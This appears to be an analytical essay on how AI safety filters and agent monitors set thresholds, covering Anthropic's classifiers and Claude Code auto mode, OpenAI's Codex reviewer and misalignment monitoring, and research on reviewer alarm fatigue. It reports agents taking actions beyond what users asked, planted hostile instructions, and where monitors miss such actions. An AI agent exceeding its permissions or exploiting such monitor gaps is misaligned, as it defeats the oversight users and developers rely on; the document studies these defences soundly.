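Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector that flags about 0.1% of patients for months and then, one week in January, 5%. In the running example, a jump in the flag rate from 1.07% to 2.48% at a fixed threshold implies that the base rate has risen from 0.1% to 2%. Under a quota, the flag rate can't jump because the operator adjusts the threshold to keep it constant. The operator can infer the same rise in the base rate from the threshold's increase from 2.35 to 3.11, but only by monitoring the threshold.

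The estimate is much less reliable when harm is rare. Suppose the true false-alarm rate is 1.1% and the operator believes it is 1.0%. If the true base rate is 2%, the formula gives 2.1%, which is close enough. If the true base rate is 0.1%, it gives 0.24%. If the true base rate is 0.001%, or 10 harmful items in a million, it gives 0.14%, which is more than a hundred times the true rate.

Real traffic may not always behave like this. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, argue that we should not expect it to when the features of an item cause its class, or when a class contains subclasses that grow at different rates. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accept both points but think the objection is overstated, since in many problems the class causes the features. For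 example, an infection causes a fever and a cough. As an epidemic spreads, more people have these symptoms, but the symptoms of an infected person stay the same unless the organism mutates.

The disputed case is a golfer who plays only when free and when the weather is pleasant. A classifier that uses only the weather predicts golf on every pleasant day. If half of all days are pleasant and the golfer is free on half of all days, independently of the weather, the classifier has a false-alarm rate of one third, meaning it is wrong on a third of the days without golf. If the golfer then gets a busier job and is free only one day in ten, golf becomes rarer and the false-alarm rate rises to 47%, even though the classifier and the weather haven't changed.

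Safety filters probably face both kinds of problem. A thief who wants passwords writes a prompt to get them, so the intention causes the text. More thieves would then mean more prompts of the same kind. But if "harmful" means "breaks a written policy", the text determines the label, and a change in what people ask about can alter both the base rate and the error rates.

The subclass problem applies even when the class causes the features. Fawcett and Flach give the example of mobile phone fraud, where groups of fraudsters behave differently and grow at different rates. In the running example, suppose the 1,000 harmful items consist of 750 attacks of a familiar kind, of which the filter catches 90%, and 250 of a new kind, of which it catches 30%. The overall catch rate is 75%. If the new kind grows to 2,250 a day and the familiar kind stays at 750, the catch rate falls to 45%, though neither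 kind has become harder to catch. The false-alarm rate stays at 1% because the harmless items haven't changed. A guarantee about false alarms can therefore still hold after a guarantee about misses has failed, as long as harmless traffic stays the same.

Medicine has the most data on whether error rates stay the same as prevalence changes, and the data suggest that they don't. In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, they compared studies where the disease was relatively common with studies where it was relatively rare. In the quarter of studies with the highest prevalence, the odds of detecting a sick person were 1.47 times those in the lowest quarter, while the odds of clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times those in the lowest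 quarter.

If the running example followed that pattern when harm rose to 2%, the catch rate would rise from 75% to about 81%, and the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.1%. The old threshold would produce about 37,000 flags a day instead of 24,800. The analogy is loose, because in half of the meta-analyses the median prevalence was between about 12% and 41%, far above the base rates of most filters. The studies also show an association, which may come from the kinds of patients they enrolled.

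Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why the rates might change. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar for diabetes, and tests are wrong most often for people near the cut-off. When the whole population shifts towards illness, a larger share of sick people are well past the cut-off, so the test catches more of them. A larger share of healthy people are also close to the cut-off, so the false alarm rate rises too. Harm in text is often a matter of degree as well, with many borderline cases between a chemistry question and a recipe for a bomb.

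A test set that leaves out borderline cases makes any filter look better than it is. Usher-Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. One study evaluated it on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and controls from an orthopaedic clinic, and it caught 97% of infections and cleared 97% of controls. In a second study, on the general population, it caught 72% of infections and cleared 92% of uninfected people. For a doctor whose patients have a 10% chance of infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. An operator who sets a filter's threshold using blatant attacks and plainly innocent questions is relying on a test set like the first study's, which leaves out the borderline cases.

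## Which rule do deployed AI filters follow?

Developers usually publish the rates their filters achieved without saying which number they fixed in advance. Anthropic has described two filters in enough detail to reconstruct the rule. In both, it limits misses at a first stage that uses little compute, and false alarms or flags at a second stage that uses more. OpenAI has published results and procedures for its filters, but few settings.

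### Anthropic's filter for weapons questions

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, describes a filter that stops its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To compare several versions of the filter, Anthropic set thresholds so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot.

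This fixes a flag rate, but it is a weaker commitment than an intervention quota, which would move the threshold whenever the flag rate on live traffic drifted away from 0.1%. Anthropic set the threshold on old conversations and then measured how often the filter refused requests in production:

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Refusals on production traffic | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts |
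|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The last-generation system and the exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the question, each refused 0.1% of requests on WildChat. On production traffic, both refused fewer than 0.1%, but the last-generation system refused nearly twice as many as the exchange classifier. A refusal rate measured on one body of traffic is therefore only a rough guide to the rate on another.

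Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% it reported for the first version in 2025 to 0.05% for the production system. Compared with the last-generation system in the table, the drop is about a third, and the production system refuses more requests than the two versions before it. Its clearest advantage over those two is that it uses an eighth of the compute the earlier cascade needed.

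The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores live traffic without acting on it. The deployment ran on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The figure counts every request the filter would have refused, harmful or not.

If harmful requests are rare, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.05%, but it is close to 0.05% only if much less than 0.05% of requests are harmful. Suppose one request in 5,000 is harmful and the filter catches 75% of harmful requests. Those catches make up 0.015 of the 0.05 percentage points, so the false-alarm rate is 0.035%. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explicitly assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of the total, and so calculate costs from harmless traffic alone.

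Two filters with the same overall flag rate can also wrongly flag different users. When Anthropic set a probe and two larger classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others. A chemist could therefore face a much higher false-alarm rate than the average user.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives no comparable rate of misses for the production system. Anthropic had people attack each system and counted the high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The testers found one such attack on the production system in about 198,000 attempts. This is not a miss rate, because many of the attempts may have failed for reasons unrelated to the filter. At the earlier cascade's rate, the testers would have found 1.7 on average, so the production system may be no harder to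 break than the cascade was.

### How a cascade divides the work

The production system is a cascade. Its first stage, a linear probe, escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier. The final score for these exchanges is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the larger classifier's score (45%). The system refuses 0.05% of requests, so about one escalation in 110 leads to a refusal.

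Because so few escalations end in a refusal, Anthropic can set the probe's threshold far lower than it could if every flag blocked the user.

In the earlier cascade, Anthropic tuned the two stages by different rules. It set the first stage's threshold to flag the "vast majority" of examples from internal attack data, which caps the miss rate, although the paper doesn't give a number. It set the second stage's threshold by flag rate, so that the classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat when run on its own. The share of traffic that the first stage escalated was not fixed, and came to about 10%.

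That share matters because it determines the cost. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost of a cascade as

total cost = cost of first stage + *f* × cost of second stage,

where *f* is the share of harmless items that the first stage escalates. The published figures fit this formula well. In the earlier cascade, a small language model screened all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the cost of 27.8 units. The remaining 6.4 units paid for running the larger classifier on a tenth of traffic, so running it on everything would cost about 64. The production system replaces the small language model with the probe, which reuses calculations the guarded model makes anyway and costs almost nothing. Running the larger classifier on 5.5% of traffic then costs 5.5% of 64, or 3.5 units, which matches the production system's total in the table.

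The escalation rate is thus a computing budget, much as an intervention quota is a budget for reviewers' time. It also rises with the share of harmful traffic, but only mildly. If 2% of traffic became harmful and the probe escalated all of it, the larger classifier would have about a third more work. Under a 1% false-alarm cap, the same change would give the reviewers in the running example more than twice as many flags to read.

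Adding a weak first stage can make a filter slightly more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found cascades that performed better than their strongest classifier did alone. They think this is because the two models made different mistakes, so the weak model screened out a larger share of the strong model's false alarms than of its correct flags. They warn that the gain may not hold if people deliberately target the first stage.

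### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. By default it asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and users approve 93% of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode, introduced in March 2026, in which a filter makes these decisions instead.

Fixed rules let the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check. A language model judges other actions, such as shell commands and web requests. In the first stage, it gives a one-word verdict under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the verdict is to block, the model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and that second verdict is final. Neither stage produces a numerical score, so the wording of the instructions serves as the threshold.

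Anthropic tested the filter on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 52 dangerous actions come from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because it grows only when an agent attempts something dangerous in real work, and 52 cases give only a loose estimate of the miss rate. The 6.6% can't come from a single pass over the set, since it would correspond to 3.4 actions, but it may be an average over repeated runs.

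Anthropic tuned the first stage to catch more of the 52 actions than the second stage does, and accepted the resulting 8.5% false-alarm rate. The second stage clears 95% of those false alarms, but it also releases 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage caught. A cascade that blocks an action only when it fails both checks will miss at least as many dangerous actions as its first stage does.

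Whether the trade is worth making depends on the base rate of dangerous actions, which Anthropic doesn't give. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, then over a million actions the second stage would prevent about 81,000 false alarms and let through about 104 more dangerous actions, or about 780 false alarms prevented for each additional miss. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, the ratio would be about 7,800 to one.

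The 0.4% may be a flag rate. Anthropic defines it as the share of benign actions that the filter blocks, but does not describe checking that the 10,000 actions were benign. If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, correct blocks would account for about 0.08 of the 0.4 percentage points, so the distinction matters little unless dangerous actions are much more common.

A cascade can catch more harmful items with less human review than a single filter with a quota. In the running example, a filter with a 5% miss cap flags about 88,550 items a day, of which 950 are harmful. If a second stage checks these flags and performs as well as the one in auto mode, about 5,000 flags remain, and 844 of them are harmful. The single filter with a quota of 10,000 flags catches only 741 harmful items and creates about twice as much work for reviewers.

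However, the cascade as a whole misses 16% of harmful items, which exceeds the 5% cap. Lowering the first threshold further can't fix this. If the second stage releases 11% of the harmful items it receives, the cascade misses at least 11%, even when the first stage escalates everything. An operator who promises a miss rate has to measure it at the end of the cascade.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and compares it with what users would otherwise do. Auto mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all approval requests, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checked every action. Anthropic does not recommend it as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. Anthropic tried to correct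 this by changing the instructions, but found no change that did more good than harm.

### Limits on the number of blocks

Auto mode's second limit is on the number of blocked actions. When the filter blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and hands control to a person. If nobody is available, it ends the session.

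Auto mode's count stops the agent from continuing freely when the filter keeps blocking its actions. An intervention quota has the opposite effect, because it forces the filter to become more lenient when suspicious items are common. Anthropic describes the count as a backstop against an agent that repeatedly pushes towards something the user wouldn't want.

False alarms alone rarely trigger it. At a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, the agent would reach 20 after only about 235 actions. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, which is doubtful because an unusual but legitimate task may set off the filter repeatedly.

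OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar limit. According to OpenAI's user documentation, *Auto-review*, the system interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after 10 denials among the last 50 reviews in the same turn. The second limit is on a rate, because it takes effect when the reviewer denies 20% of recent requests. A long, mostly harmless run could eventually reach Anthropic's total of 20 denials but stay within OpenAI's limits if the denials were spread out.

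### OpenAI's reviewers and monitors

The reviewer that issued those denials is a separate agent that approves or denies actions in the user's place. Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach, and needs approval to do anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

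The reviewer denied 1% of the actions it reviewed, or 0.07% of all actions. It's unclear how these figures compare with auto mode's 0.4%, because Anthropic doesn't specify whether its 10,000 test actions included any that its fixed rules would have approved without a check.

In OpenAI's measurements, the reviewer accepted 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is close to a false-alarm rate if users' decisions are treated as correct. But Trębacz and colleagues say that users sometimes approve commands they don't understand or are too tired to examine, so some of the 0.9% may be correct denials.

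The researchers measured misses on artificial cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's instructions and 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions planted in material the agent reads. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering to the second set, the catch rate fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of these because it rated them as not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with the rating, so part of the miss rate reflects disagreement about what counts as harm.

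On a harder benchmark, the reviewer denied at least one action in 96.1% of the dangerous runs. This rate is per run, so it isn't comparable with the per-action rates.

OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents for signs that they are acting against their instructions. IT Brief UK reported in March 2026 that the system had covered tens of millions of records of agents' work over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which OpenAI passed to its safety and security staff. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

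A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day. If the system covered 20 million trajectories, it sent roughly one in 20,000 to people for review. That rate could result from a threshold chosen to suit a small review team, or from one chosen for its error rates if the agents rarely misbehave. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged every case employees raised separately, as well as some they had not raised. This is encouraging, but employees can report only the cases they notice, which are probably easier to detect.

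By October 2026 this system had become a longer cascade. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, review by a model, investigation by an agent, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. As in Anthropic's cascade, the check that uses the least compute comes first.

OpenAI also uses flag counts to compare models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison requires a fixed threshold, because under a quota both models would draw the same number of flags. The monitor must also detect both models' misbehaviour equally well. If Astra's misbehaviour were harder to recognise, it would draw fewer flags even if it misbehaved as often as Sol.

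### When the filter stops a customer's agent

OpenAI offers similar monitoring to businesses that build on its models. Its customer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, explains that the system reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can block the conversation or only send an alert, depending on how the customer's software connects to the model.

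When OpenAI's filter blocks a request, the customer's software receives an error. OpenAI tells customers to stop further actions in that conversation, keep the records and have a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. There is no general way to resume the conversation. Customers can subscribe to alerts, which may give the category of concern but not a full report.

OpenAI states that a flag does not prove that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. It acknowledges that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but its guide gives neither a flag rate nor an error rate.

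The same false-alarm rate would harm these customers much more than it harms users of auto mode. A false alarm in auto mode usually makes the agent retry once, but here it can permanently end a conversation. A correct flag may also be less useful, because the monitoring runs alongside the agent and an action may be complete before the system reacts. Under the cost rule for setting thresholds, both differences favour a higher threshold than in a filter that checks each action in advance. Stopping the agent late can still prevent its next actions, though.

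### Targets and results

A target is a number that the developer fixes before measuring the filter, and a result is whatever the measurement gives. The published accounts contain many results and few targets:

| Filter | What the developer fixed or aimed for | Data | Left to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, earlier cascade, first stage | Flag the "vast majority" of attacks | Internal attack data | Share escalated |
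| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, earlier cascade, second stage | Flag rate of 0.1% when used alone | WildChat | Production refusals and misses |
| Auto mode, first stage | Catch more than the second stage | 52 real dangerous actions | False alarms |
| Auto mode, both stages | No numerical target given | Three test sets | False alarms and misses |
| Codex reviewer | No numerical target given | Users' approvals and artificial cases | Denials and misses |

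The 0.1% flag rate on WildChat is the clearest target, but the main text of *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 0.1% over 0.05% or 0.5%. It does say that Anthropic wanted fewer refusals because the original system's 0.38% refusal rate and the amount of computation it needed had made it hard to deploy.

OpenAI uses another filter, a model that reviews code written by people and agents. OpenAI puts the model's precision ahead of its catch rate because it thinks defences often fail by being impractical, but it gives no number. This priority differs from both a quota and an error-rate cap. If bugs became rarer, a reviewer with a fixed threshold would become less precise, and OpenAI would have to raise the threshold to keep the reviewer's comments equally reliable.

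Trębacz and colleagues report that the results gave them enough confidence to use the Codex reviewer inside OpenAI. They describe it as conservative enough for the security teams and unobtrusive enough for everyday work. They made this judgement about a finished filter and don't say what result would have changed it. By contrast, both companies publish exact limits on consecutive and total blocks, but neither explains why an agent should get three chances in a row rather than two or five.

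Without a target, outsiders can't tell when a filter has stopped working as intended. If the refusal rate on Claude's production traffic rose from 0.05% to 0.08%, the cause could be more attacks, more false alarms or a deliberate change of threshold. With a published cap on false alarms, Anthropic could at least check a sample of refusals and report whether it had stayed within the cap.

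## Do more alarms make reviewers less careful?

The running example has assumed that if the filter flags 741 harmful items, reviewers recognise all 741. Real reviewers get tired and distrustful, and may start to approve flagged items without checking them properly. This is called alarm fatigue, and it has two main explanations. One is that people receive too many alarms. The other is that too many of the alarms are false, so people learn that an alarm usually means nothing.

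A quota limits the number of alarms but not the share that are false. With a quota of 10,000 flags a day, less than 0.1% of flags are correct when traffic contains 10 harmful items, 7.4% when it contains 1,000, and 91% when it contains 20,000. Reviewers have the same amount to read in all three cases, so they will be equally careful in each if volume alone makes people careless. If false alarms make people careless, reviewers will be least careful when harm is rarest.

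The two causes are hard to separate because they usually change together. Cutting the quota from 10,000 flags to about 5,700 raises the threshold, which raises precision from 7.4% to 12%. If reviewers then became more careful, the operator would not know whether fewer flags or higher precision was responsible.

### One dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test with AI agents. Through a research vendor, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with its coding agent, which asked for their permission as it worked. Once per session, the experiment replaced a routine request with an obviously dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no damage.

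The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the filter that replaces most of these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%.

People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

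This decline fits both explanations. Each session had only one planted dangerous command, so a tester who had answered 50 prompts had presumably also seen 50 false alarms. The decline may also reflect differences between people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and Anthropic doesn't say it assigned session lengths at random. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50, and more likely to approve a dangerous command at any point.

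Most of the failures need another explanation, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before many prompts could have tired them. Some may have picked up the habit of approving prompts in earlier work. They also had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because the test put none of their own code at risk. Anthropic was also studying a product that it was about to make the default.

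Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

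### Evidence on the number of alarms

Some people respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of the users of its command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. It attributes the habit to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. A quota could make prompts rare enough for people to leave them on.

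Hospitals have much longer experience with this problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians' records system produced about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

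The researchers compared clinicians above and below the median on several measures:

| Measure | Median | Reminders accepted by clinicians above the median | Reminders accepted by clinicians below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per patient visit | 3.2 | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 26.2% | 17.0% | 25.4% |
| Patient visits per year | 1,357 | 21.8% | 20.6% |

After adjusting for other differences, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. This is a relative drop, so with two more reminders, a 20% acceptance rate would fall to about 10%. The rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received them about the same patient that year. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative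 alerts because they couldn't check more than a million alerts by hand.

Both explanations therefore have some support. But the number of visits made no difference, even though a clinician with twice as many visits receives roughly twice as many reminders over the year. The number of alarms arriving at once seems to be what matters. A daily quota doesn't control that, since a reviewer can still receive most of the day's flags in one burst.

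The study doesn't prove that reminders cause inattention, because sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave the clinician less time for each. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which contradicts a simple account of overload.

Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians stop noticing an alert as they get used to it. They followed six newly introduced reminders, and responses peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder. Late in the season, many patients had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. In an earlier trial that they cite, responses to an alert about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Earlier findings on the number of messages or alerts also conflict. In one randomised trial, each additional public health message per week cut the odds that recipients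 remembered a message's content by 41%, but an influential review of drug alerts found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

A small experiment with an AI agent found no benefit from fewer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group of 34 had to approve or refuse each action. For another group of 44, a model approved eight of the harmless actions, leaving ten prompts. This cut the number of prompts by 44% and raised the share that deserved refusal from 39% to 70%.

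By either explanation, the second group should have been more careful. But it approved 46.1% of the excessive actions, compared with 40.3% in the first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants spent only about two minutes in total on decisions, so the experiment is weak evidence about how reviewers behave over an eight-hour shift. Some approvals may have been sensible. At least 84% of each group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few travellers would mind.

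A third group of 35 participants wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me" and received about 11 prompts on average. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, the highest share of the three groups. Yan cautions that this comparison is weaker because each participant's rules determined which prompts appeared. Still, fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions about those that remain.

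### Evidence on false alarms

To isolate the effect of false alarms, an experiment has to change their share while keeping the total number of alarms the same. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) did this with 51 participants, recruited mainly from computing mailing lists and security courses at a US university. Each participant judged 50 alarms about logins from two places too far apart for one person to have travelled between them in the time between logins. Real attacks accounted for 25 of the alarms in one group and seven in the other. The paper reports false alarm rates of 50% and 86%, but these are the shares of alarms that were false, so in the terms used here precision was 50% and 14%.

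| | Half the alarms false | 86% of the alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Real attacks escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time on the task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The difference in attacks caught was not statistically significant, though with only seven attacks to find in one group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Layman and Roden emphasise the fall in the share of escalations that were correct, but most of that fall can be explained by the second group having more false alarms and fewer attacks. The first group escalated about a fifth of its false alarms. If the second group had done the same, about 39% of its escalations would have been correct. The equal share of correct decisions also suggests that the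 two groups judged alarms about equally well.

The clearest effect was that the group with more false alarms took 40% longer. If they had stopped caring, we would expect them to speed up. One participant in that group described escalating many doubtful cases to avoid missing a threat. Over an hour, low precision made reviewers slower but not clearly less careful. The delay still matters to an operator, because a team whose reviewers take 40% longer can read only about 70% as many flags in the same time.

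False alarms had a stronger effect in a driving study. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos and measured how fast they spotted hazards. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard. Warning beeps helped drivers respond up to about 400 milliseconds faster, even though the system gave no warning for a fifth of the hazards.

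In the second experiment, only half of the videos contained a hazard, and some beeps were false alarms. The beeps were correct 80% of the time for one group of drivers and 50% of the time for another. Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. Both groups seem to have ignored the warnings.

Song and Wolfe suggest that drivers may react to the number of false alarms as well as to their share. Even the better system gave 20 false alarms in a session, whereas several earlier simulator studies in which drivers kept using imperfect warnings had eight or fewer. If this is right, the two explanations partly merge, since

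number of false alarms = number of flags × (1 − precision),

and an operator can reduce the left-hand side by cutting flags or by raising precision. The experiment doesn't establish that, however. The drivers were already about 93% accurate, which left little room for a warning to help, and hazards were also less frequent in the second experiment. A driver who ignores a beep can also still see the road, while a reviewer who skims a flag may be the last person to look at it.

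People don't always abandon a poor alarm, either. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students sorted good products from faulty ones with help from an automatic aid. The aid was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% for the rest, and the task was designed so that an unaided person's accuracy would fall in between. Students who trusted the aid more relied on it more, but students followed the better aid too little and still used the worse one. Telling them after each decision whether they were right improved their use of the better aid but not the worse one. Reviewers of a safety filter seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them when they have dismissed a flag on something harmful.

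Professional security analysts complain about the number and quality of alarms. In a survey reported in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), 14 of 20 analysts said that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. The paper describes tedious checking that leads to burnout and eventually to desensitisation. The survey is evidence of what analysts experience, but it doesn't show how many attacks they miss. However, an earlier study cited in the paper found that analysts don't regard false alarms as a significant problem.

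### Alarms that are hard to judge

Interviews with 21 security staff suggest one reason for the disagreement. Alahmadi and colleagues found that most of the "false positives" had correctly detected what they were designed to detect. For instance, a tool might report an outdated version of Java that the organisation keeps because an old system needs it. Analysts call these alarms benign triggers and distinguish them from alarms that report something that isn't there.

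Safety filters probably produce many benign triggers too. A filter may correctly detect that a question concerns a toxin but have no information showing that the user is a toxicologist. Moving the threshold does little to separate this user from a poisoner who asks the same question. The filter or the reviewer needs more context to tell them apart.

Prompts can also fail because they don't show what the reviewer needs to see. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links uninformative approvals to 31 of its 290 reports. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A user could read the request carefully and still have no basis for a decision. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, 20 junior doctors in Australia described a similar problem with alerts that took too much effort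 to interpret. They also reported alerts they didn't notice and alerts they processed with mental shortcuts. Fewer alarms might help with those last two problems, but wouldn't make an alert easier to interpret.

### Why a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue

Clinicians dismiss most of the alerts they see. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when doctors prescribe drugs. Across the studies, doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of the alerts. But experts who checked the overrides against guidelines and patient records judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate. For drug allergy alerts, the appropriate share was at least 63% in every study, while for drug interaction alerts it ranged from 0% to 95%.

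An override rate depends mostly on the precision of the alarms, and it can be the same for a perfect reviewer and one who pays no attention. With a quota of 10,000 flags in the running example, a perfect reviewer confirms the 741 harmful items and dismisses the other 9,259, an override rate of 93%. A reviewer who confirms 741 flags at random has the same override rate but finds only about 55 of the harmful items.

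Even a careless reviewer can have a high share of appropriate overrides. One who dismissed all 10,000 flags unread would be right 93% of the time. To measure care, an operator has to know how reviewers handled the harmful items, as in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands.

The same problem affects approval rates for agents. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, and takes the contrast as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. That may be true, but if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only those will approve 99.9%. A plan also gives users more to disagree with, including matters of taste unrelated to safety.

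Other research on coding agents supports both readings. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be supervising the agent by interrupting it instead of by approving each action.

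A better sign of attention is whether people override selectively. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2020) analysed 102,887 alerts in a South Korean emergency department. Doctors overrode 64% of alerts overall, but 57% for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Senior doctors also overrode fewer alerts than residents. This suggests that doctors were reading at least some of the alerts, although alerts about very ill patients may have been correct more often.

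Changes in an override rate are equally hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. The pharmacists may have started paying more attention, but the rate could also have fallen simply because the hospital removed alerts they always overrode. Suppose they had overridden 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital then removed 50 that they always overrode. They would now override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without treating any of those alerts differently.

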